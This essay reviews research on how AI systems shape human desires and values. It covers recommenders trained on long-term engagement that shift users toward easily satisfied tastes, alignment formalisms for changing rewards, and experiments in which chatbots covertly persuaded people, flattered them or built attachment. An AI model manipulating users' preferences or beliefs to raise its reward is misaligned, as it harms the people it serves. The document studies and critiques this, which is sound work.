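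There is little experimental evidence on whether machines can spread desires in this way. *Grasp and remember* (Kafkas, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) repeated the video experiment with 74 psychology students. Half saw a human hand grasp some of the objects, and half saw a robotic hand do so. Overall, the students rated grasped objects at 48 out of 100 and untouched ones at 45.7. According to the abstract, human actions raised preference more than robotic ones did, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), so it could easily be due to chance. Students remembered objects better if a human hand had grasped them, but not if a robotic hand had. The robotic hand was plainly mechanical and had no voice, so a fluent chatbot might influence people more, or in a quite different way.

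### The wish for someone else to do the wanting

Luara Karlson-Carp, in *Prosthetic Desirer*, suggests why people might want to see desire in a machine. She starts from *Females*, in which the critic Andrea Long Chu claims that everyone deep down wants someone else to do their desiring for them. Karlson-Carp also draws on the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, who held that desire always arises from a sense of lack. In her view, an ordinary product promises to satisfy a desire, while AI promises another being that will desire on the user's behalf.

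Karlson-Carp describes an advertisement for an AI assistant in which a listless young person can't decide whether to brush their teeth, fold clothes or make breakfast first, so the assistant puts the tasks in order. She says that when she struggles with such things, it is sometimes because of a hangover, but more often because she can't bear for other people to see her wanting things she may not get. An app that treats this as a scheduling problem lets her avoid finding out what she wants. It also gives her an excuse, because "without desire, we bear no responsibility". She thinks people get worse at dealing with one another as a result, since love requires someone to risk saying what they want.

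The essay rests on psychoanalytic theory and Karlson-Carp's own experience, and the advertisement can be read differently. The young person may want clean teeth and breakfast but have trouble getting started. An app that helped would do the planning for them without changing what they want. In Harry Frankfurt's terms, it might even help them act on the desires they want to be moved by. Karlson-Carp's account fits better when someone asks a chatbot which career to pursue or whether to stay married, and hopes to be told what to do.

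Someone who asks a chatbot what to want may get back a tidier version of what they had already hinted at. *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022), another study that draws on Lacan, finds that language models behave as if their one desire were to discover and meet the user's desires, although it concludes that the models have no desires. Don Quixote could learn from Amadis what to want because Amadis's story was the same whoever read it, but a chatbot's answers can change to suit the user.

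### Whether everyone would copy the same source

Chatbots learn from human writing, but the wants they suggest are not simply an average of human wants. *Computational Scapegoats* describes standard model training as copying human patterns to produce unsurprising language, and expresses doubt that this can reproduce the sense of lack from which human desire grows. Writing is also a skewed record of what people want, because they write more about ambition and romance than about wanting a quiet afternoon.

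Companies then deliberately shape the result. According to the newsletter suhairk, Anthropic has a "constitution" of about 20,000 words that sets out the character its chatbot Claude should have. Burgis told Conversations with Tyler that Anthropic had invited him and about 14 others, all Christians as far as he knew, to spend two days commenting on it. He declined, partly because he suspected the company mainly wanted to be able to say it had consulted some Christians. A small group of people is deciding what sort of model millions of others will consult, which looks much like what Burgis calls engineering desire.

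Even so, Burgis bets that AI will weaken social contagion. He expects it to offer people an education that suits them and to let those who teach themselves pursue an idea without caring what anyone else is reading. This is plausible for people who already know what interests them, but less so for those who don't know what to want and ask AI for suggestions.

Personalised answers may not help that person much either. The New Atlantis' *AI Is a Hall of Mirrors* points out that a system which recommends things "for you" relies on data about other people, and offers you what people of your type have liked. Two users of different types would get different suggestions, but each might grow more like others of the same type. We would need measurements to tell whether this is already making whole societies less varied.

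Girard's theory also leaves out whether anyone profits from the copying, which matters a great deal with chatbots. Amadis gained nothing when Don Quixote copied him, but a company that runs a chatbot can make money from what its users come to want, and it can track which suggestions they follow.

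## Systems rewarded for satisfying desires they can also shape

A company that tracks which suggestions its users follow can change what they want, even if it has no view about what they should want. Suppose the company trains software to choose what to show each user, with the goal of keeping users as satisfied as possible over a month. The software can do this by finding things a user already likes, or by changing the user's preferences so that they are easier to satisfy. Researchers use the term "induced preference shift" for a change in a user's preferences caused by the system that serves them.

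### How a score can reward changing someone

Sam, a user of a hypothetical reading app, likes varied reading. When the app gives him what he likes, he rates the day 0.6 out of 1, since good articles on new subjects are hard to find. A user who wants short clips is easier to please and rates a day of them 0.9. The app can turn Sam into that kind of user by pushing clips at him for one day, a day he rates 0.2.

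Over 30 days, the app scores 30 × 0.6 = 18 if it serves Sam as he is. If it shifts him, it scores 0.2 on the first day and 0.9 on each of the other 29, or 26.3 in all, so an app that maximises its total score will shift him.

Before the change, Sam would have rated a day of clips at 0.3. By his original values, the month of clips is therefore worth 0.2 + 29 × 0.3 = 8.9, less than half as much as a month of varied reading. The app's score doesn't reflect this because Sam rates each day by the values he has on that day.

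This can happen without anyone planning it. Developers often train such systems by reinforcement learning, in which software tries many actions and learns to repeat those that led to higher scores. Among thousands of new users, some will happen to see a lot of clips in their first days. If those users are more satisfied for the rest of the month, training will make the app show more clips to new users. The app doesn't need a concept of taste, because the way users change is a pattern in the data like any other.

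Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, warned in a 2019 book that systems built simply to satisfy people's future preferences would push people toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), a study led by Micah Carroll at Berkeley and co-written by Russell, tested this on simulated users. It compared a recommender trained to maximise engagement over a long period with a "myopic" one that optimised only for the next step. The long-term recommender got more engagement, 7.49 against 5.71. But judged by the preferences users had started with, its choices scored −0.08, against 1.99 for the myopic one. It had moved most users into the same narrow range of tastes, where their choices were easier to predict.

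The researchers then trained a recommender whose score also counted how users' original preferences would rate each item, and how users would have rated it if they had been getting random recommendations all along. The score by original preferences rose to 6.21. Engagement fell by nearly 30%, to 5.28, which Carroll and colleagues call a slight loss, but a company that depends on engagement might not accept it. They had designed the simulation so that a recommender could score higher by changing users' preferences. The simulation shows that training can find this strategy, but not how often it does so in real products.

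### Whose ratings should count

Sam's month of clips has two scores, 26.3 and 8.9, because he has had two sets of preferences. The usual mathematical model of decisions over time, the Markov decision process, doesn't allow for this because its rule for giving rewards never changes. The model consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. The aim is to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected sum of rewards.

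Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let it change. Their Dynamic Reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, has five parts:

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of states of the world, and A is the set of actions the system can take. Θ is the set of states of mind, θ, that the person could be in. T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ) is the probability of the next state of the world and the person's next state of mind, given the current ones and the system's action. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the rating that someone in state θ would give an action a that takes the world from s to s′. In Sam's case, Θ has two members, the reader and the clip-watcher, and under T a day of clips turns the first into the second.

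A person's state θ includes everything about them that affects their ratings, such as beliefs and moods. Ruth, the retired teacher, would have a new θ even if only her beliefs about her friends had changed. Carroll and colleagues think that a change in belief alone should generally not count as a change in reward, but developers' methods for learning what people want cannot reliably distinguish the two.

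Sometimes a single policy is best according to every θ the person could reach. When no such policy exists, they call the situation normatively ambiguous. Their main example is Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. He assigns −100 to each step at which a system shows him some and 10 to each step at which it doesn't. But seeing them turns him into a believer, and he then assigns 100 to each step with them and −100 to each step without them. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate it.

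The paper compares eight notions of alignment, which differ in whose ratings they count. The table gives the best policy for Bob and for Derek under each.

| Notion | What the system maximises | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Ratings the person gives at each step | Makes him a believer | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | Ratings the person would give at the end, looking back | Makes him a believer | Pushes him into poetry until the last step |
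| Initial reward | Ratings by the person's starting preferences | Leaves him alone, but would keep a believer believing | Pushes him into poetry and keeps him there |
| Natural shifts reward | Ratings by the preferences the person would have had without the system | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time ratings, if preferences develop just as they would without the system | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
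| Myopic reward | The person's present rating of the next step only | Leaves him alone, but would keep a believer believing | Pushes him into poetry |
| Privileged reward | Ratings by one θ that the designer picks | Depends on the θ | Depends on the θ |
| ParetoUD | An outcome that no θ rates below doing nothing | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

Sam's app maximises real-time reward, as do recommenders trained on clicks. By this measure, turning Bob into a believer scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 over three steps, while leaving him alone scores 30. A defender of real-time reward could argue that if these ratings are right, Bob and Sam are better off changed. This argument works only if ratings given at different times can be added up, and if a 0.9 from Sam the clip-watcher means as much as a 0.9 from Sam the reader would have. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. Sam may simply have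 become less demanding.

Final reward gives a system even more freedom to influence people, because the ratings of the person's earlier selves no longer count. The standard way of training chatbots on human feedback is similar, since people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced their judgement. Carroll and colleagues imagine a woman, Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for junk food. If the assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health leads to more satisfaction than encouraging her to eat well, it will do that instead, and Alice will end up eating badly and feeling fine about it.

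Initial reward gives the right answer for Sam because, by his original values, 18 is better than 8.9. It works less well for someone whose starting preferences are bad for him. A therapy chatbot trained on what a patient wants at the start, when he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, might keep encouraging those patterns after he would otherwise have begun to question them. Asking people again from time to time doesn't necessarily help, because Bob the believer would ask for more conspiracy theories. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) similarly worry that personal assistants could pull users back toward the values they held when the assistants learned them.

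Derek's case shows that initial reward can also lead a system to change what a person wants. While ambitious, Derek rates being a poet highest, so the system makes him one, even though this gives him new preferences by which he is miserable. Natural shifts reward suits the patient better because it accounts for changes that would have happened anyway. But without the system Derek would have stayed ambitious, so natural shifts reward also leads the system to make him a poet.

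A system that looks only one step ahead will leave Sam as he is, since 0.6 today is better than 0.2, but it can also favour clickbait, which gets a higher rating now and leaves people disillusioned afterwards. A system that looked further ahead would take the later loss into account, which was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. But a longer horizon can also give the system a reason to change people. Carroll and colleagues prove this for simple cases in which a person can be in only two states and cannot go back after changing. If the average rating the system can get after the change is higher than the best it can get without it, the change earns more real-time reward whenever the period is long enough. For Sam, that takes three days, by which point shifting him has earned 2.0 and serving him as he was would have earned 1.8.

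Privileged reward avoids the problem only if someone can say which θ is the right one. A well-known candidate, proposed by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2004, is what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Nobody can enter that state and report what they want, and no known method can reliably infer it from people's biased judgements.

Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid unwanted influence, but they also avoid most other influence. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which a policy π has if EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every possible self θ of a person. Here EU_θ is the total rating that θ would be expected to give, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Each possible self can therefore veto any policy it would rate below doing nothing. If several policies qualify, ParetoUD picks one that no other qualifying policy improves on for some selves without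 being worse for others. Often, doing nothing is the only policy that qualifies.

Another example shows how much ParetoUD can rule out. Diana is lying on the couch, tired and scrolling through bad news. An AI personal trainer could nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want it to, but if she exercised, she would feel energetic and be glad of the nudges, including those she would get when tired. Under ParetoUD, the trainer would not nudge her. Her case has exactly the same numbers as Bob's, with nudges in place of conspiracy theories, so no rule based only on the states, probabilities and ratings can have the AI nudge Diana but leave Bob alone.

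This seems to me the most important result in the paper. An obvious reply is that the model leaves out whatever makes the two cases different, and that a better model would include it. Carroll and colleagues accept that the result depends partly on this omission, but they doubt that designers could get all the missing information from people's ratings, especially for a system that has to handle every kind of influence from hobbies to political parties. Someone would also have to decide what the missing information is, which means deciding when a change of values is legitimate.

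### Limits on how far a system may move someone

In *Constructive Alignment*, presented at a workshop in January 2026, Kanwal and Tran start from the view that influence on preferences is natural and that no design can remove it. They object that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing. They would let a system do the best it can for a person's well-being within five constraints, without asking which self is right. The constraint most relevant to Sam is "bounded influence", which limits how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences.

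To measure a shift, Kanwal and Tran compare the system's policy π with a baseline policy π₀. At each time t they take the preferences the person would have on average under each policy and measure the distance d between them:

Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀])

The sum of Δ(t) over the whole period must not exceed a budget B, and Δ(t) must never exceed a limit δ.

δ is meant to limit the speed of change, but the rule as written limits the size of the gap between a person's original and current tastes. Suppose Sam's original taste is 0, a full conversion to clips is 1, and δ is 0.3. An app that moved him from 0 to 0.3 overnight would satisfy the rule, while one that moved him by 0.01 a day would break it after a month. To limit speed, the rule would have to cap how much the gap can grow from one day to the next, which is an easy change to make.

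Because the budget counts every day that a gap lasts, changing someone late uses less of it than changing them early. Suppose B is 10 and there is no other limit. Converting Sam on the first day creates a gap of 1 for the remaining 29 days, which exceeds the budget. Converting him on day 20 creates the same gap for only 10 days, which is allowed. The app then earns 19 × 0.6 + 0.2 + 10 × 0.9 = 20.6, still more than the 18 it gets for leaving him alone, and Sam ends the month just as changed as if it had converted him on the first day. The app couldn't do this if δ were also set at 0.3, so the budget needs to be combined with that limit.

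The choice of baseline also matters. For a recommender, "doing nothing" might mean showing the newest items, the most popular ones or a random selection, and each would affect people's tastes differently. Carroll and colleagues used random recommendations in their simulation to represent having no recommender, and admitted that this was only an approximation.

### The case of a teacher

Part of a teacher's job is to change what pupils care about. A chemistry teacher may start the year with a class that wants only to pass, and be pleased if by summer a few pupils want to know why an experiment failed even though nobody is marking it. A rule that forbids this kind of influence is too strict, whether for her or for an AI tutor.

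ParetoUD comes close to forbidding it. A bored pupil who would rather have no lesson can veto the lesson, even if his later self would be grateful for it. The teacher could still give lessons that both the present pupil and his later self prefer to no lesson, and good teachers do look for these, but it would be hard to build a whole course out of them.

Bounded influence does no better if the baseline is a year without a teacher. The more her pupils come to care about chemistry, the further they move from that baseline and the sooner she exceeds the limit. Kanwal and Tran anticipate this problem and suggest that in education the baseline could be a human tutor. An AI tutor that changes pupils just as a human would then has no measured influence, so the limit doesn't restrict its teaching.

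This rule works only if the human tutor's influence is acceptable. Some tutors make pupils curious and others make them care mainly about beating their classmates, so someone has to choose which tutor the AI should copy. The rule also treats an AI tutor that is much better than the human at making pupils curious the same as one that is much worse, because it measures only how much the AI's influence differs from the human's.

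Two of the other constraints help a little. "Epistemic integrity" requires that the system not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences, which rules out a tutor that interests pupils in chemistry by lying about the salaries. "Reflective endorsement" requires that the person, looking back at the end, have little regret about what happened. But the pupil looks back with the values the tutor gave him, and final reward has the same flaw. A tutor that taught him to despise slower pupils, without ever saying anything false, could satisfy both constraints. Only the limits on influence would restrain that tutor, and they would restrict teaching a love of chemistry just as much.

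Kanwal and Tran acknowledge much of this. They leave the distance measure, the budget and the baseline for others to settle, and say that a baseline of no intervention is not good enough for someone already on a harmful path, such as addiction. I think bounded influence works better as an alarm than as a rule. Carroll and colleagues proposed something like this in 2022: designers would estimate a recommender's effect on preferences before releasing it, and investigate if it differed a lot from changes they had reason to trust. A person could then look at what had changed and decide whether it was more like Diana's case or Bob's.

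### What deployed systems are known to do

This shows that some systems have an incentive to change their users. There is much less evidence about whether real systems act on that incentive. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the extent of unwanted influence on preferences in practice "has yet to be measured".

Some of the conditions are in place. YouTube and Meta have worked on recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, and training for long-term engagement was already a growing trend in 2022. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues described clickbait and chatbots that flatter their users as "consistent with" their model's predictions. This is weak evidence, because both have simpler explanations. A chatbot that flatters someone may only be satisfying an existing wish for praise, and people were curious about lurid headlines long before recommenders existed.

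Kanwal and Tran cite larger studies of real platforms. In an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, altering what appeared in their feeds changed the emotions they expressed. In another study, people who lost access to Facebook before the 2018 American elections followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. These studies give good reason to think that platforms affect people, but neither shows that a system changed people to make them easier to satisfy, or that training favoured the change because it raised a score. The first measured expressed emotion, which can change without any change in what a person cares about. The second compared Facebook with no Facebook, so other users' posts could have caused the effects as much as the software that ranked them.

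They also cite evidence that recommenders lead people to consume more similar things over time without making them more satisfied overall. This is a change in behaviour, so it has the same problem as counting Ruth's letters. People may watch the same videos because those are the ones they see, and may return to their old choices when they have a wider selection.

A company with a large platform could learn more by randomly assigning new users to a recommender trained on their satisfaction over a month or one trained only on their next click. After some months, it could offer both groups the same wide choice with no recommendations. If the groups still chose differently, the company would know that the recommender had changed more than their options. It could then check whether the first group had moved toward tastes that are easier to satisfy, and ask them what they thought of the change.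 It would also need to check that their beliefs about what was on offer weren't all that had changed. Researchers outside the company usually cannot assign its users to different recommenders, but they can assign volunteers to different chatbots.

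## What experiments with chatbots have found

Researchers have begun to randomly assign volunteers to chatbots and measure what the volunteers value or want afterwards. Random assignment matters because people who choose to spend time with a chatbot may already differ from other people. In four studies from 2025 and 2026, some chatbots helped people think without steering them, others argued for a moral theory or against a particular moral judgement, and others behaved like a friend.

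The studies use different scales, so some of their results are easier to compare as d, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By a common rule of thumb, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

### Values that shift during a conversation

Shalom Schwartz's questionnaires measure how a person's values rank against each other. Almost everyone approves of both success and kindness, so people differ mainly in which they put first when the two conflict.

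Schwartz arranges nineteen values in a circle. Neighboring values tend to go together, and opposite values tend to conflict. The circle has four large sections. Self-enhancement, which includes achievement and power, lies opposite self-transcendence, which is concern for other people and nature. Openness to change, which includes thinking for oneself and seeking excitement, lies opposite conservation, which includes security, tradition and conformity. Self-enhancement and openness to change make up "personal focus", because they concern a person's own interests. Conservation and self-transcendence make up "social focus".

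The revised questionnaire consists of 57 short portraits of people, and respondents rate from 1 to 6 how much each person is like them. Researchers then subtract each respondent's average rating from that person's scores. This gives the same result for someone who rates every portrait 5 and someone who rates every portrait 3, because their priorities are the same.

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, used the questionnaire to test whether a chatbot can shift people's priorities without trying to. They asked 200 American adults to give advice on three real dilemmas from Reddit, each setting someone's own interests against other people's. In one, a person must choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying with a partner who likes where they live now. In another, an 18-year-old with a sports scholarship wants to become a personal trainer, but his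 stepfather wants him to study law for the family's reputation. After writing advice on each dilemma, participants rated 19 of the portraits, never the same one twice.

Before giving advice on the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The chatbot had instructions to be a "thinking partner" and never to recommend an action or argue for a value. The other 50 read a fixed text, also written by AI, that restated the considerations in the dilemma.

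Participants who talked to a chatbot moved toward personal focus by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than those who read the text (d = 0.37 to 0.51). Their average scores went from the social side before the conversation to the personal side afterwards. Almost all of the shift came from self-enhancement, as participants said they were more like people who care about success or influence. They didn't say they cared less about others. The effect was about the same size for all three chatbots, and participants who thought more highly of their chatbot did not shift more.

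The difference had almost disappeared by the third dilemma, which participants considered without AI. The chatbot groups' scores fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points, and the readers' scores rose by 0.11, which accounts for roughly a third of the narrowing. Both the people who had talked to a chatbot and those who hadn't therefore ended the session slightly more focused on themselves than they had started.

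It isn't clear that the chatbots' own values caused the shift. Rahman and colleagues suspect they did, because earlier audits found that commercial models express values typical of rich Western countries, where people put more weight on autonomy and achievement. But participants whose advice borrowed more from their chatbot's words did not shift more. The conversations also took about four minutes longer than reading the text, so the extra time spent thinking may have been enough to cause the shift, and ten minutes of talking with a friend might have the same effect.

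Even a shift this short could matter to someone making a decision. A person who accepts a job in another city ten minutes after talking to a chatbot will still have to move after their priorities return to normal.

### Moral judgements that stayed changed

Conversations had longer-lasting effects when the chatbot defended a position. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-4o for *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*. One argued from deontology, the view that some acts are wrong even if they would do more good than harm. The other argued from utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most well-being overall.

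In the first of two experiments, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas on their own. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots, assigned at random, and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged the same 20 dilemmas alone.

Counting how often people accept a harmful act would not show why they accept it. Someone might do so because they care about consequences or because they don't much mind harming people. The researchers therefore used a method called process dissociation, which gives separate scores for the two tendencies. In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act would do more good than harm, so the two moral theories disagree. In the other ten, a similar act would do too little good to justify it, so both theories reject it. Call the share of acts a person rejects in the first ten I, for incongruent, and the share in the other ten C, for congruent. The utilitarian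 score U and the deontological score D are then:

U = C − I

D = I / (1 − U)

U is high if a person's answers depend on the consequences. D is high if the person tends to reject harm when the consequences don't determine their answer. For example, someone who rejects nine of the ten acts that do too little good, and four of the ten that do more good than harm, has a U of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and a D of 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. D can't be calculated for someone whose answers are perfectly utilitarian, because that would mean dividing by zero, so the researchers had to leave out a few such people.

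Each chatbot raised people's scores for its own theory and had no clear effect on their scores for the other. On a standardised scale, average deontological scores rose from −0.23 to 0.60 among people who talked to the deontological chatbot and were still at 0.37 two weeks later, so about 72% of the increase remained. Average utilitarian scores rose from −0.24 to 0.60 among people who talked to the utilitarian chatbot and were at 0.44 two weeks later, so about 81% of the increase remained.

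This experiment had no group without a chatbot, so it is unclear how far each chatbot moved people from where they would otherwise have been. But answering the same dilemmas three times would affect both groups alike, so it could not explain why they moved in different directions. A second experiment, with 274 Americans, included people who judged the dilemmas alone. Compared with them, people who had talked to the deontological chatbot had higher deontological scores (d = 0.77), and people who had talked to the utilitarian one had higher utilitarian scores (d = 0.67). The second experiment had no follow-up, so only the first provides evidence that the effects last.

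In the second experiment, Lyu and colleagues also asked participants for their opinions on 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had not been told to discuss. They report that the deontological chatbot reduced support for almost all of them by raising people's deontological scores. The estimated effect was largest for freedom of choice on abortion, at about half a point on a seven-point scale. Support also fell for using torture on terrorists and restricting gun ownership. The researchers argue that this happened because people who worry about doing wrong hesitate to endorse any new policy. They found no such effect for the utilitarian chatbot.

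The policy results are weaker than they look. They estimate an indirect effect by combining the chatbot's effect on people's moral scores with the relation between those scores and people's opinions on policy. The researchers changed the scores experimentally, but that relation is only a correlation. Religious belief, for instance, could give someone both a high deontological score and a dislike of abortion. A more direct test would compare average support for each policy between the groups, but the main results don't include that comparison.

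Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested whether a chatbot could change specific moral judgements. In Hong Kong, 53 young adults rated eight acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After rating each act, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes. In four of the conversations, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the participant's rating without saying so. In the other four, it chatted about something harmless, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Participants rated each act again straight after the conversation, and 47 of them rated the acts again about two weeks later.

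If a participant had rated an act above 5, the chatbot tried to make it seem less serious. The average rating for these acts fell from 7.48 to 6.98, and was 6.81 two weeks later. If the rating was below 5, the chatbot tried to make the act seem worse. Among the 26 returning participants with ratings this low, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44, and was 4.67 two weeks later.

However, ratings can move this way without any persuasion. Someone who rates an act 8 may have been in a harsh mood, and will probably rate it closer to their usual score next time. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it would look just like successful persuasion here because the chatbot always pushed ratings toward the middle of the scale. The average rating of the four acts the chatbot didn't discuss hardly changed, but regression to the mean could still have happened, since high ratings that fell and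 low ratings that rose would cancel out.

Teng and colleagues checked for regression to the mean by separating the high and low ratings of the acts the chatbot hadn't discussed. Immediately after the conversations, neither had changed significantly, while ratings of the discussed acts had, so regression doesn't explain the immediate effect. But over the next two weeks, the high ratings of undiscussed acts fell, as regression would predict. Ratings of the discussed acts stayed where the chatbot had moved them, and the researchers conclude that the persuasion lasted.

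This conclusion is less secure than the one about the immediate effect. If ratings of undiscussed acts fell while ratings of discussed acts did not change, the gap between them narrowed. Teng and colleagues do not report a comparison of the total change from the first rating to the last, which would show how much of the gap remained. For low ratings, their test of the later change found no significant difference, and it involved few people. They also say that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, but the immediate and later ratings did not differ significantly.

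The change was also narrow. Participants also rated how much punishment each person deserved, and the chatbot had no clear overall effect on these ratings two weeks later. Someone who had really come to see favouritism as less serious might be expected to want a milder punishment for it. But the researchers point out that the chatbot's instructions targeted only the ratings of immorality, and that people may judge wrongness and punishment separately.

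Participants found the chatbot equally likeable and convincing whether or not it was trying to persuade them. Teng and colleagues infer from this that participants didn't notice the attempt to influence them. The evidence for that is weak, since people can notice that a chatbot is trying to persuade them and still like it.

### Liking a chatbot less and wanting it more

A chatbot might also make people want more of its company without arguing for anything. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes liking, the pleasure something gives, from wanting, the pull toward getting more of it. Wanting in this sense is a desire, not a value. Liking and wanting usually go together, but his research on rats showed that they depend on partly different brain systems. Rats with almost no dopamine stop seeking food, yet still show signs of pleasure when they taste sugar. People with an addiction can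 crave a drug more while enjoying it less.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) looked for the same split in people who talk to friendly chatbots. They ran two experiments with a total of 3,534 British adults. In the larger one, about 2,000 people talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, about 1,500 people had a single session and answered more questions a month later.

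The researchers made five versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 model that differed in how much they sought a relationship with the user. They used a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal activity as it writes. Multiplying the vector by a positive number made the chatbot warmer, so that it joked, expressed feelings and claimed to have had experiences of its own. Multiplying by a negative number made it formal and impersonal. Users can often talk a chatbot out of a manner set by written instructions, but they could not easily change these manners. The researchers randomly assigned each person a version and a topic, either personal matters or British politics.

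After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the difference was only 4 points. People had grown a little tired of the relationship-seeking versions and had come to like the others more.

Attachment showed the opposite trend. Each week, participants rated how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Agreement was 6 points higher on average for the relationship-seeking versions and rose faster over the month. At the end of the month, people who had used these versions were also nearly 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A single session with a friendly version had no detectable effect on that inclination a month later. Over the same four weeks, people's sense that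 the chatbot understood them declined.

The researchers detected no lasting benefit alongside the attachment. The friendly versions put people in a slightly better mood just after a conversation, but this effect shrank over the month. They had no discernible effect on a combined measure of depression, anxiety and well-being, or on a combined measure of loneliness and social connection. People who had discussed personal matters for a month were in very slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics (by 0.06 standard deviations).

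The strongest effects on attachment came from a multiplier of 0.5, and people found the friendliest version, at 1, less appealing. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they had become more relationship-seeking. The typical model from 2025 matched a multiplier of about 0.28, not far from the most effective setting. The researchers warn that developers who train chatbots on people's first impressions will overestimate how much users will like a friendly one after a month.

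The study's measure of wanting is its weakest part. It relies mainly on one question about sadness, and scores rose mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. Someone can be sad that a pleasant evening class has ended without craving another. The question about future companionship is closer to Berridge's idea of wanting, but it measures what people expect to do rather than what they later do.

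To measure attachment, the researchers also gave participants the option of spending a little extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. People were about twice as likely to say goodbye after a month of conversations as after one session, but the researchers had not randomly assigned people between the two experiments. The friendly versions had no clear overall effect on goodbyes, since users of the most formal version also said goodbye fairly often.

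About 23% of participants wanted the chatbot more over time while liking it less. About a quarter would have shown this pattern if liking and wanting had each risen or fallen at random, so the figure is not alarming by itself. Better evidence for concern is that the pattern was more common among users of the relationship-seeking versions. For every 23 people who used one of these instead of a relationship-avoiding version, about one more person showed the pattern.

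*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. Kirk and colleagues compared chatbots only with other chatbots, so part of the general rise in attachment they saw may come from doing any enjoyable activity every weekday for a month, though that can't explain why attachment rose faster with the friendly versions.

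Other studies have followed people over weeks or months but lacked a suitable comparison. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), people felt slightly less lonely after four weeks of using a chatbot but also spent slightly less time with other people. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes, as the researchers acknowledge. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) found that signs of withdrawal when without AI rose 18% in one group, and that the sense of being unable to cut down rose by a similar amount in another. That sense did not increase in the first group, so the two results don't quite support each other.

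*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, for about a year. Sustained companionship with AI predicted lower well-being, apparently because users had less contact with other people. But people may turn to a chatbot because their friendships are already fading, and only 439 of the 1,182 participants answered the second survey. Even if chatbots did reduce users' contact with other people, users might, like Ruth the retired teacher, still value that contact as much as ever.

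### Why some effects lasted longer than others

The effect of the neutral conversations about Reddit dilemmas faded within minutes, while the effect of the chatbots that argued for a moral theory lasted at least two weeks. One explanation is that an argument gives people something to remember. A person who has accepted a reason for never sacrificing one life to save others can recall it the next time the question comes up. A neutral conversation may only bring some considerations to mind, and psychologists have long known that such effects fade as people turn to other things. Rahman and colleagues explain their own result this way. They also mention an earlier half-hour exercise aimed at a particular value, whose effects other researchers still detected four weeks later.

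People also spent much longer with the chatbots that defended a theory. Lyu and colleagues recorded 6,106 exchanges in their first experiment, or about 49 per person. In the neutral conversations, the typical participant sent five messages.

But a chatbot's effect on opinions can fade even when it has a position to defend. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a chatbot tried to persuade British adults to adopt a particular stance on a political issue, in conversations averaging nine minutes. A month later, 36% to 42% of the change in their opinions remained. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports a steeper decline. Some months after the conversations, about 14% of the AI's original effect remained, while the human persuaders' effects were no longer detectable.

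A conversation can also have a lasting effect without promoting an opinion. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) tested conversations meant to make people more aware that they might be wrong. Among 400 participants, these moderately raised scores for intellectual humility, and the full increase remained two weeks later. The conversations didn't favour any side of an argument, but they had a purpose, unlike Rahman and colleagues' neutral ones.

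The table shows how much of each effect remained and what the researchers asked about at the end.

| Study | What the chatbot was for | Final questions | Time since conversation | Share of effect left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Helping people think | A new dilemma and new portraits | Minutes | Almost none |
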